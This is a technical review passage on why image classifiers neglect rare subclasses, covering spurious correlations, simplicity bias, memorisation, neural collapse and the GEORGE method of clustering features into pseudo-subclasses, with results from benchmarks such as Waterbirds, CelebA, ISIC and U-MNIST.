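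Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found a similar effect in linear regression. They measured how far a model's output follows the spurious part of an input, such as a blue background, after swapping the boat in front of it for an unrelated object. With enough data, the model learned essentially no spurious correlation unless training penalized large weights. At the penalty that gave the lowest ordinary test loss, a stronger penalty would have increased the model's reliance on the spurious feature, so a developer who tunes the penalty for average performance will tend to accept some of that reliance.

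### Simplicity bias

Logistic regression has a single best solution, but a neural network has many, and the one it reaches depends on the order in which it learns features. Networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Backgrounds and medical devices are often simpler to recognise than the object or disease itself, so networks tend to learn them first.

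Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for the spurious feature to come first, using an approximation that treats the training of very wide networks as nearly linear. If the spurious and true features have strengths β_s and β_c, and α is again the rare share, the condition is

β_s(1 − 2α) > β_c.

The factor 1 − 2α is the share of images where the spurious feature agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. With a rare share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird for early training to make the network worse on the rare images than it was at the start, raising its loss on them above log 2, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a similar initial drop in performance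 for small classes.

Fazla and Hashemi also trained a network on Waterbirds, then tested it separately on the bird and the background from images of landbirds on land. Its scores for the background settled much faster than its scores for the bird.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) examines whether the network later recovers. Each input is a long list of −1s and +1s. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called XOR that no linear classifier can express. The third entry equals the label in all but a small share of inputs, and the remaining entries are noise. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a network with two layers of weights, trained on fresh examples at every step so that it could not memorise individual ones.

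Early in training, the weights on both the spurious and the true feature grow exponentially, but those on the spurious feature get a much larger initial push. The network soon predicts from the spurious third entry alone. The margins on the common inputs then become large, which makes their gradients small, and the weights on the true feature almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if the share of rare inputs is small enough relative to the length of the input, accuracy tends to 1 on the common inputs and 0 on the rare ones, even after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious entry.

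Their equations also suggest how a larger rare subclass can avoid being neglected. The spurious weight stops growing once the network's confidence on the common inputs equals their share of the data. With a rare share of 10%, this happens at 90% confidence. The common inputs, 90% of the data, then have a slope of 0.1, and the rare 10% have a slope of 0.9, so their influences cancel. In simulations with a large enough rare share, some neurons then learned the true feature, though others kept the spurious one. In a simplified version of the theory, the growth rate of the true feature for a rare share of 1% is about a quarter of the rate for 10%.

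The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects the outcome. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, an optimiser that makes a model learn features at more even speeds, on handwritten digits with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and simplicity bias favoured it.

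### Networks that fit every training image

The weights π_c matter less once a network is large enough to fit its whole training set. If the loss is nearly zero on every subclass, it is nearly zero under any weighting, so minimising average loss no longer favours one subclass over another. The network can still do badly on new images of the rare subclass, but it is then failing to generalise.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this by training models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They used a reweighted loss that gave each group (a combination of label and spurious attribute) the same total weight. The table gives worst-group error rates.

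| Dataset and model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training image in those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorisation, meaning that the models fit the rare images through details that do not carry over to new images.

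The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 90% of the examples belonged to the majority and the spurious features were much less noisy than the true ones. Increasing model size no longer hurt the worst group when they either replaced the spurious features with noise or made the groups equal in size.

One explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training images are rare, and that the background gives the wrong answer only for those 50. The true feature is so noisy that it gives the wrong answer for 100. A network that relies on the background then has to memorise 50 images, while one that relies on the true feature has to memorise 100. Both can reach zero training loss, but training would favour the first because it memorises fewer images.

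Sagawa and colleagues analysed why linear classifiers whose inputs include many noise features can favour a spurious feature over the true one. Noise is almost unrelated between examples, so the classifier can correct its answer on one training example by putting weight on that example's noise, with little effect on the others. Each correction increases the norm of the weights. When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent tends to the solution with the smallest norm for a given margin. The squared norm grows with the number of rare examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy true feature. For a majority share of at least 99.95% and suitable noise levels, they proved that a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group.

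In the two-dimensional example above, the same preference for a small norm helped the classifier learn the rare subclass, because there were no noise features to memorise and it could fit the rare points only by relying on the second feature. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without such noise in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. They used data in which a strong spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without example-specific noise, the classifier learned the spurious feature first, then shifted to the true one and did well on new rare examples. With the noise, it memorised the rare training examples and kept relying on the spurious feature.

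In the linear theory, reweighting the groups has no effect on a model that can fit every training example, because the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same solution. (Group DRO has a similar weakness and needs strong regularisation with large networks.) Discarding common images does change the solution, because it leaves fewer examples that the true feature would misclassify. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which kept only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network. Developers need to know the groups to discard images this way.

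More data may help if the true feature is complex but reliable. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. If the rare subclass remains the same share of the data, a larger dataset contains more exceptions to the spurious rule, while a better rule still has to be described only once. Their theory predicts that networks switch to the complex feature once there is enough data, and networks did so on a partly artificial benchmark. If the true feature is noisy, as in the theory of Sagawa and colleagues, exceptions to the better rule also increase with the size of the dataset, so more data brings no such advantage.

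### How much of the failure is memorisation

Some networks do not reach zero training loss on the rare images. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of a network trained to minimize average loss on Waterbirds.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
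| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Most of the 60-point gap in test accuracy between the two kinds of landbird was already present in training, where the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water. Neglect therefore explains more of the gap than memorisation does. Accuracy also drops from training to test by about 12 points in each rare group and less than 2 in each common one, which is what memorisation would produce.

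You and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that stores the rare images. They switched off up to three channels (sets of neurons that share the same weights), chosen for their large influence on a group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the rare groups and by about 2 in the common ones. This alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because rare images that the network barely gets right would be sensitive to almost any disturbance. Test accuracy on the rare groups, however, stayed fairly stable when they altered the same channels. This is more persuasive, because borderline test images should have been just as sensitive. *FairDropout* (2025) likewise found that it takes fewer neurons to change a network's prediction on a rare training image than on a common one.

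Larger networks are not always worse on rare subclasses. Sagawa and colleagues found that they were worse with the reweighted loss, but with ordinary average loss, worst-group error was high at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under average loss and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger networks did better if they had been pretrained on another dataset, with ResNet152 cutting worst-group error by about 18% compared with the much smaller ResNet18. Size did not help networks trained from scratch. One plausible reason is that pretraining had already supplied useful features for recognising birds, so the network depended less on the background.

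Nearly all of this theory assumes a spurious feature. A model can also do badly on a subclass because it has too few examples to show how the subclass varies. This may have happened with the dolphins in CIFAR-100 when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images. Giving the remaining images more weight can't replace the missing variety.

### Inherent hardness

Some subclasses do badly under any training method. Sohoni and colleagues define the inherent hardness of a task as the lowest worst-case error that any classifier in a given family can achieve,

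inherent hardness = min over *f* in *F* of max over *c* of P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *z* = *c*),

where *F* is the family, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. The definition assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so neither can lower this error.

The two-dimensional example becomes inherently hard if the classifier sees only the first feature. The common subclass of class +1 and the rare subclass of class −1 then both have their centres at 4. If each subclass is treated as a point, the classifier cannot tell them apart and must treat both the same way. Its lowest possible error on the worst subclass is 50%, which it achieves by guessing. Group DRO would gain nothing by giving the rare subclass more weight beyond that point, because any further drop in its error would raise the error on the common subclass by the same amount. With the second feature restored,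 the classifier can separate the two subclasses again.

When a subclass is hard to classify, improving accuracy on it takes more informative inputs, such as a further scan for a fracture that barely shows on an x-ray, or a more expressive family of classifiers. For example, a small network can learn XOR, which is hard for linear classifiers. When training neglects a subclass, the remedy is to change the training objective or the balance of the data, which requires some knowledge of the subclasses.

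A gap in accuracy does not show whether training neglected a subclass or the subclass is harder to classify. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even predictors optimal for each subgroup can perform unequally, because one subgroup may contain more uncertain cases. If researchers have subclass labels, they can compare ordinary training with oracle group DRO. A large improvement on the worst subclass is good evidence of neglect. The lack of a large improvement is weaker evidence of hardness, since memorisation, wrong labels or too few images could also explain it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) advises developers to investigate the likely causes of errors before choosing a remedy for particular subgroups.

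Both explanations are plausible for collapsed lungs without a chest drain. The commercial software Seah and colleagues tested did far better on such cases than the network Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied. The two test sets differed, but a gap that large suggests most of the earlier network's weakness was avoidable.

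## Why neglected subclasses can often be seen in the network's features

A network trained only on coarse labels often has features that contain information about the subclasses. The features are the numbers the network computes for an image just before its final layer. ResNet-50, which Sohoni and colleagues used for three of their four datasets, computes 2,048 of them. With two superclasses, the final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers and predicts one class if the sum is above a threshold and the other if below. The weights define a single direction in feature space, and only an image's position along that direction affects the prediction.

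### What a gap in accuracy implies

A network's prediction depends only on its features, so two subclasses of the same superclass must get the same accuracy if their features have the same distribution. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a network therefore can't do worse on one subclass than on another unless its features distinguish them to some degree. This explains why mislabelling one of the random groups of mammograms in the study by Stanley and colleagues harmed all three equally.

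When a network is less accurate on one subclass than another, the images can also be sorted crudely by subclass by separating those it got right from those it got wrong. Sohoni and colleagues consider two equally common subclasses with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. With 500 images of each, the network makes 50 errors on the better subclass and 200 on the worse one, so 80% of the errors come from the worse subclass. Of the 750 images it gets right, 60% come from the better one. Assigning the correctly classified images to the better subclass and the errors to the worse one would therefore be right for 65% of the images.

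The next table extends the calculation to a subclass that makes up only 5% of its superclass.

| Share of images in the worse subclass | Accuracy on the better and worse subclass | Errors per 1,000 images from each | Share of errors from the worse subclass | Share of the worse subclass among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 and 0.60 | 50 and 200 | 80% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.98 and 0.60 | 19 and 20 | 51% | 40% |
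| 5% | 0.90 and 0.60 | 95 and 20 | 17% | 40% |

If accuracy is 0.98 on the common subclass and 0.60 on the rare one, about half of the errors are rare images, ten times their share of the superclass. But the errors include only 20 of the 50 rare images. The other 30 are among the 961 images the network got right, where they make up 3%. If accuracy on the common subclass is instead 0.90, as in the original example, errors on common images outnumber those on rare ones by almost five to one.

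The argument implies only that the subclasses partly separate along the direction that the final layer uses, not that they form distinct clusters. Suppose that each subclass's positions along this direction follow a bell curve, and that both curves have the same width. Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.60 then put the centres 1.8 standard deviations apart. Two such curves add up to a single hump if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, so a plot of the superclass along this direction would show one peak and no visible sign of the rare subclass.

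The gap must also exist on the images being sorted. A network that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it, so the argument does not apply to the features of those images, even if the network fails on new images of the rare subclass.

### Structure that the labels do not require

Features often separate subclasses more clearly than the argument guarantees. The final layer needs the images of a superclass to be on the correct side of a boundary, but they don't have to be close together. The network also computes its features from pixels, so images that look alike tend to get similar features.

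*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) proves a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. The artificial inputs form four groups, each scattered around its own centre, with two groups labelled +1 and two labelled −1. After a certain amount of training, two inputs from the same group have much more similar features than two inputs from different groups with the same label. This happens because the neurons align more closely with the centres of the groups than with the noise in individual inputs. The proof assumes far more input dimensions than training examples. It also assumes groups of equal size, so it does not cover rare subclasses.

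Stanley and colleagues trained a mammography network only on the labels "dense" and "not dense", but along the direction in which its features varied most, the images were still ordered by the four density subclasses, A to D. Wrong labels could destroy part of this order. When the researchers mislabelled some subclass C images from Hologic machines, which produced most of the data, the features of subclasses C and D overlapped in images from all three machine manufacturers.

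The network's design also affects how clearly subclasses separate in its features. Sohoni and colleagues compared two small networks on U-MNIST, the digit dataset with few 8s. One was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image. The other was fully connected, so each neuron in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. In a plot of the features for the superclass of digits 0 to 4, the convolutional network separated the digits into clear clusters, while the fully connected one mixed them much more. The plot is evidence only about common subclasses, because the rare 8s belong to the other superclass.

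Yang and colleagues found subclass clusters in two families of convolutional networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG, so convolution alone is not enough to produce them. Unlike VGG, ResNet and DenseNet have connections that skip layers, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of those connections. How clear the clusters were also depended on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

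### Neural collapse

Training also pulls the features of each class together. If training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class converge on their mean, and the class means move to equal distances from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this neural collapse in 2020. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as the suppression of all other information about the class. If this were literally true, the features would contain no information about the subclasses.

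Much of the theory of neural collapse treats the features of each training image as variables that training can set to any value. The loss is then lowest when all the images of a class have the same, optimal features. Yang and colleagues object that this model leaves out the images themselves, whereas a real network has to compute similar features from images that may look very different.

Researchers measure collapse by comparing the variation within classes with the variation between them:

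NC₁ = (1/*K*) × Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where *K* is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. With a single feature, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by *K*. Full collapse means that NC₁ is zero.

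Subclasses can be clearly separated even when NC₁ is tiny. Suppose there is one feature and two classes, with means at −10 and 10. Each class has two equally common subclasses, centred 0.1 to either side of the class mean, and each subclass has a standard deviation of 0.02. NC₁ is about 0.00005, and each class would look like a single point on a plot of both, but the centres of its two subclasses are ten standard deviations apart.

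Yang and colleagues found this kind of structure in a real network. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the features appeared to collapse. Within each pair, features from the same original class were still closer together than features from different original classes. The difference remained after 1,000 epochs.

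To measure how much information was left, the researchers reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. They divided each pair into two clusters, then trained a linear classifier on the features with the clusters as labels. It reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes, nearly as high as a network trained on all ten labels. This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew that each pair contained two equally common classes, and most pairs combined very different objects. They also found separation between subclasses with no accuracy gap, so performance gaps can't explain it.

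Similar subclasses were harder to separate. When Yang and colleagues trained the network on the 20 standard superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though buses and trains remained apart from the two-wheelers. Superclasses formed at random gave much clearer clusters. Superclasses in practice are more like the standard ones, since people usually give the same label to things that have something in common.

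Collapse may also be rare when networks are trained in the ordinary way on hidden stratification benchmarks. Hill and colleagues suspected that the features of Waterbirds and CelebA collapse to class means dominated by the common subclasses, which would bias the classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 for more than three times the usual number of steps, but NC₁ did not approach zero. It fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. This value was within a factor of ten of NC₁ on held-out images.

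Their measurement used 100,352 numbers per image, which matches ResNet-50's 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. The network normally averages over these positions before its final layer, and the averaged features could be more collapsed than the full set they measured.

Neglecting a subclass may help to prevent collapse, because its misclassified images keep the training loss from becoming small. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved that a three-layer network's features are close to collapse when both the training loss and its gradient are small. The less loss remains, the closer they must be. In the Waterbirds network that You and colleagues studied, more than half of the landbirds on water were still misclassified in training, so a result of this kind gives no reason to expect full collapse there. Remaining loss does not protect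 a network that has memorised its rare images, because those images then add little to the loss.

### Losses that erase subclasses

Some training methods collapse classes more strongly than others. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice, but supervised contrastive training can drive features towards it. Contrastive training makes the features of images with the same label more similar and those of images with different labels less similar. In theory, its loss is lowest when all images in a class have identical features.

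In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how much subclass information remains in a network's features after training on coarse labels. They froze the trained networks and trained a linear classifier to recognise the subclasses from the features. For comparison, they also used unsupervised contrastive training, which ignores the labels and makes features similar only for altered copies of the same image. The table gives subclass accuracy in per cent.

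| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2 superclasses | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | MNIST, 2 superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 95.4 |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 77.6 | 60.5 | 98.4 |
| Supervised, with a term that spreads out each class | 77.1 | 58.7 | 98.5 |
| The same, with features from an autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 99.0 |

Supervised contrastive training lost the most information about subclasses, especially on CIFAR-10, where the two superclasses were animals and vehicles. Even there, much of the information remained. For comparison, guessing an image's subclass from its superclass alone would be right only 20% of the time on any of these datasets.

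Spreading out a class doesn't guarantee that its subclasses form clusters. If a loss rewards only distance between images of the same class, any two of them could swap places without changing it, so a Labrador's features could end up among those of the Chihuahuas. Chen and colleagues showed that the error in recognising subclasses depends on the ratio

σ(*z*)/*s*(*y*),

where σ(*z*) is the average distance of a subclass's images from their own centre, and *s*(*y*) is the average distance of the whole class's images from the class centre. A low ratio means tight subclasses in a spread-out class. It reached 1.94 with supervised contrastive training, but no more than 1.05 with the spreading term and altered copies of the images. The altered copies helped because they gave similar images a reason to have similar features. Without them, subclass accuracy fell by 35.4 points.

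An autoencoder also helps, because it learns to reconstruct each image from a short list of numbers and so has to keep visual details that aren't needed to predict the labels. Chen and colleagues added these numbers to the network's own features.

Chen and colleagues clustered features from supervised contrastive training and from ordinary training, then compared the clusters with the known subclasses. On the medical benchmark ISIC, the contrastive features gave the better match, scoring 92.5 out of 100 compared with 74.0 for ordinary training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they gave the worse match.

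Subclass information can also disappear late in training. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports training a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, although superclass accuracy never declined. Subclass accuracy ended at 26%, much lower than the 56% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same dataset with a different training set-up.

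Xue and colleagues attribute the decline to simplicity bias. They proved that in a linear model, some of the solutions with the lowest possible loss keep the subclasses apart on new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Their experiment suggests that features saved partway through training may show subclasses better than the final ones. Yang and colleagues also found that the features reflected the structure of the images before they reflected the labels, but in their experiment that structure was still there at the end of training.

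### Task-trained and pretrained features

Researchers can instead cluster features from a network pretrained on a large collection of other images. Such a network wasn't trained on the coarse labels, so they can't have caused its features to collapse. Sohoni and colleagues tried this with a pretrained network called BiT. On CelebA, clusters of BiT features distinguished men from women among the non-blond faces with about 95% accuracy, while the classifier's features separated them poorly. Clustering BiT features also made the final classifier much more accurate on blond men.

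The classifier's features did poorly on CelebA despite a large accuracy gap between blond women and blond men. The gap guarantees some separation between the two groups, but not enough to isolate the men. Blond men make up 6% of the blond faces, and ordinary training gets about 40% of them right, so misclassified men are about 3.6% of all blond faces. If the network also misclassifies more than about 4% of blond women, most of the misclassified blond faces are women.

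On the other three datasets, BiT features worked worse than the classifier's own. On U-MNIST, the 8s never formed their own cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that task-specific information mattered there.

The argument from accuracy gaps applies only to the features the failing classifier uses to make its predictions, which helps explain why pretrained features can miss a failing subclass. Another network could give two subclasses the same features even though the classifier does much worse on one of them. Pretrained features may also vary mostly with things unrelated to the classifier's errors, such as pose or lighting, and clustering could group the images by those instead.

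Xue and colleagues showed a similar problem in unsupervised contrastive training. They added random information to CIFAR-10 images, so a network could tell the images apart without learning what was in them. A network with a small feature space recognised the original classes with 34% accuracy, compared with 77% for one 32 times as wide. BiT was trained differently, but its features can also leave out details that were of little use in pretraining.

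Pretraining complicates the comparison between BiT and the classifiers. The classifiers for Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC were themselves pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, before Sohoni and colleagues trained them on the coarse labels. Only the U-MNIST network started from scratch. Training a pretrained network on the coarse labels can sharpen differences that matter for the task and weaken others.

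Combining supervised contrastive training with unsupervised training can preserve more information than either alone. On CIFAR-100 images with added random information, Xue and colleagues obtained 28.1% subclass accuracy with supervised contrastive training, 34.1% with unsupervised training, and 35.7% with a weighted sum of the two losses. The combined loss also gave the highest superclass accuracy, 63.9%.

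Choosing between features is hard without subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues used a standard score for how compact and well separated clusters are. The BiT clusters scored lower than those from the classifier's own features on every dataset, including CelebA, where the BiT clusters matched the true subclasses much more closely.

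## From features to pseudo-subclasses

Clustering can turn the structure in a network's features into approximate subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues do this in the first stage of GEORGE, their method for reducing hidden stratification. They cluster the training images within each superclass and use the clusters as pseudo-subclasses in place of the unknown subclasses. In the second stage, they train with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

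The first stage has five steps:

1. Train a network on the superclass labels to minimise average loss.
2. Compute the features of every training image.
3. Reduce the features to one or two numbers per image.
4. Cluster the images of each superclass separately.
5. Assign each validation image to one of the clusters found in the training set.

Clustering each superclass separately uses the labels to keep images from different superclasses out of the same cluster, since no subclass belongs to two superclasses. Clustering all the images together might just recover the labels, because a trained classifier's features usually differ most between superclasses. The validation images need clusters too, because developers use worst-cluster accuracy to choose among saved versions of the final classifier.

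### Reducing the features

For U-MNIST and ISIC, Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the features to two dimensions. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space (here, ten) and then draws a map that keeps linked images close together. Clustering ran faster on the map than on the original features and usually gave better results.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, they kept a single number per image, its position along the direction that the final layer uses for its prediction. They call this the "loss component" because the loss is low for images far on the correct side of the decision boundary and high for those on the wrong side. If subclasses differ in accuracy, they must be at least partly separated along this direction. On Waterbirds, the loss component gave much better clusters than UMAP, and combining the two made the results worse.

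To spread the images out along this direction, the researchers trained the first network with a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, they set the penalty to 1 instead of the usual 0.0001. A strong penalty also makes it harder for a network to memorise its rare training images. Memorising them would leave few errors to sort by.

With only the loss component, the clusters are essentially ranges of the classifier's score. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE therefore largely separated the misclassified images from the rest, as Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge. A waterbird on land and a blurry waterbird on water fall in the same cluster if the network gives them the same score. Clustering by score works as a rough heuristic for finding a rare subclass when that subclass has a much higher error rate. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes a method that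 splits images by whether the network classified them correctly, without clustering.

### Gaussian mixtures

Sohoni and colleagues tried several clustering methods and settled on Gaussian mixtures, which treat the images of a superclass as draws from *k* overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The density of images at a point *v* is

p(*v*) = π₁N(*v*; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_k N(*v*; μ_k, Σ_k),

where cloud *j* has share π_j, centre μ_j and covariance Σ_j, which describes its width and shape. The fitting procedure alternates between two calculations. It computes how likely each image is to come from each cloud, then updates the clouds using those probabilities. At the end, each image joins its most likely cloud. The simpler method k-means assigns each image to the nearest centre, so it copes less well with clusters of different widths. Gaussian mixtures also match the researchers' theoretical model, in which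 each subclass is a Gaussian in feature space.

Reducing the features first is important for this method because each extra cloud adds 1 + *d* + *d*(*d* + 1)/2 parameters, where *d* is the number of features. That is six parameters for two features and about 2.1 million for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, far more than the number of images in any of the four datasets. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the pretrained BiT features without reducing them, they used k-means instead.

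### Choosing the number of clusters

Nobody knows in advance how many subclasses a superclass has, so Sohoni and colleagues tried every *k* from 2 to 10 and kept the clustering with the best average silhouette score. This score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, compares how close a point is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the point's mean distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for a point deep inside a compact, isolated cluster and negative for a point that is closer to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

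Take three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, with the first two in one cluster and the third by itself.

| Point | *a* | *b* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 |

The two clusters have mean scores of 0.775 and 0, which average 0.39. If the point at 1 joins the point at 5 instead, its score falls to −0.75 and the average over the clusters falls to −0.14, so the procedure would choose the first grouping.

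A high silhouette score does not prove that there are clusters. Cutting an evenly filled line segment in half gives an average score of about 0.63, although the segment has no gap. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so GEORGE always divides a superclass into at least two pseudo-subclasses, even when the superclass has no hidden subclasses.

### Splitting clusters to find rare subclasses

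Sohoni and colleagues found by inspection that standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. The likely reason is similar to why average-loss training neglects rare subclasses. The fit of a Gaussian mixture is a sum over images, so describing a common subclass slightly better can improve the fit more than giving a rare subclass its own Gaussian.

As a remedy, the researchers split each cluster into five parts. A part became a new cluster if it met a minimum size and its images had a higher silhouette score than before the split. The other images stayed in the original cluster.

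Suppose a cluster contains many 9s, with a few 8s off to one side. A split may cut the 9s into four parts that border one another. Because each of these parts has a close neighbour, its *b* is not much larger than its *a*, and it gets a low score. The part with the 8s is farther from the others, so it scores higher and becomes its own cluster.

The minimum size prevents tiny clusters, which can make group DRO unstable. The researchers chose the number five by looking at plots of the clusters, without using subclass labels, so this choice still depended on human judgement. They did not split clusters based on the loss component, because this produced strange divisions within a range of scores, so the step meant to recover rare subclasses was not used on Waterbirds or CelebA.

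### How well the clusters match known subclasses

Sohoni and colleagues measured how well GEORGE recovers a subclass by finding the cluster that best matched it. Precision is the share of that cluster's images that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass's images that are in the cluster. They repeated the procedure with different random seeds. The table gives the share of runs in which a cluster reached both the listed precision and the listed recall.

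| Subclass | Share of its superclass | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST: digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| ISIC: benign without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| ISIC: benign, diagnosed by biopsy (histopathology) | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |
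| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| CelebA: blond men, with BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the loss component gave high recall but low precision. A cluster with the recall and precision in the table would hold about 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but also more than 200 waterbirds on water. The cluster for blond men would hold about 1,220 of the 1,387 men and 7,500 women, together more than a third of all the blond faces. With BiT features, the cluster would hold about 940 men and only 70 women. It would miss more of the men but approximate the subclass much better.

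A cluster with low precision can still be useful. Waterbirds on land are almost four times as common in their cluster as among waterbirds in general, so giving that cluster more weight also gives them more weight. But most of the extra weight goes to waterbirds that are on water but were difficult for the network to classify.

The recall of 0.59 for patch-free lesions makes the clustering look worse than it was, because GEORGE often divided these images among several clusters. Together, those clusters had a precision above 0.99 and a recall above 0.97.

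In a fifth of the runs on U-MNIST, no cluster of 8s reached the levels in the table, so a developer who ran the method once could miss the subclass. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* describes a way to reduce this dependence on chance by repeating the clustering with different seeds and, for each image, averaging the performance of the groups it falls into.

### Subclasses that nobody had labelled

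Some clusters matched none of the subclass labels in the benchmark. In 60% of the U-MNIST runs, GEORGE split the 7s by handwriting style and often put those with a bar through the stem in a small cluster. The classifier was less than 90% accurate on these crossed 7s, although its overall accuracy was about 98%.

Clustering also separated out the biopsied lesions in ISIC. In 70% of runs, it split the patch-free images further. In one cluster, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The researchers could check this afterwards because the archive recorded how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis. The split is medically meaningful because doctors usually order a biopsy when they cannot diagnose a lesion by eye.

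The images with patches often split into clusters by patch colour, which has no obvious medical importance. Clustering finds visual differences, but someone has to look at the images to decide which differences matter.

### Too many clusters

Sohoni and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters per superclass on U-MNIST, instead of choosing it by silhouette score, and measured the final classifier's worst-case accuracy.

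| Clusters per superclass | Worst-case subclass accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

Five clusters gave the best result, matching the number of digits in each superclass. The difference between five and ten clusters is too small to mean much, because the researchers' main estimates on this dataset have a margin of error of about 0.6 points. With 100 clusters, accuracy was lower than the 93.9% from ordinary training. Each cluster contained only about 200 images on average, and many were arbitrary fragments of a digit. A fragment with a few unusually hard images can receive most of the weight in group DRO, leaving less for the 8s.

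The other datasets showed a similar rise and fall. Choosing *k* automatically gave 95.7% on U-MNIST, close to the result with the best fixed *k*, so the silhouette score was a reasonable guide to the number of clusters there.

### When the silhouette score misleads

On CelebA, the BiT clusters had a lower silhouette score than those from the classifier's own features, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected the BiT features, even though they were better.

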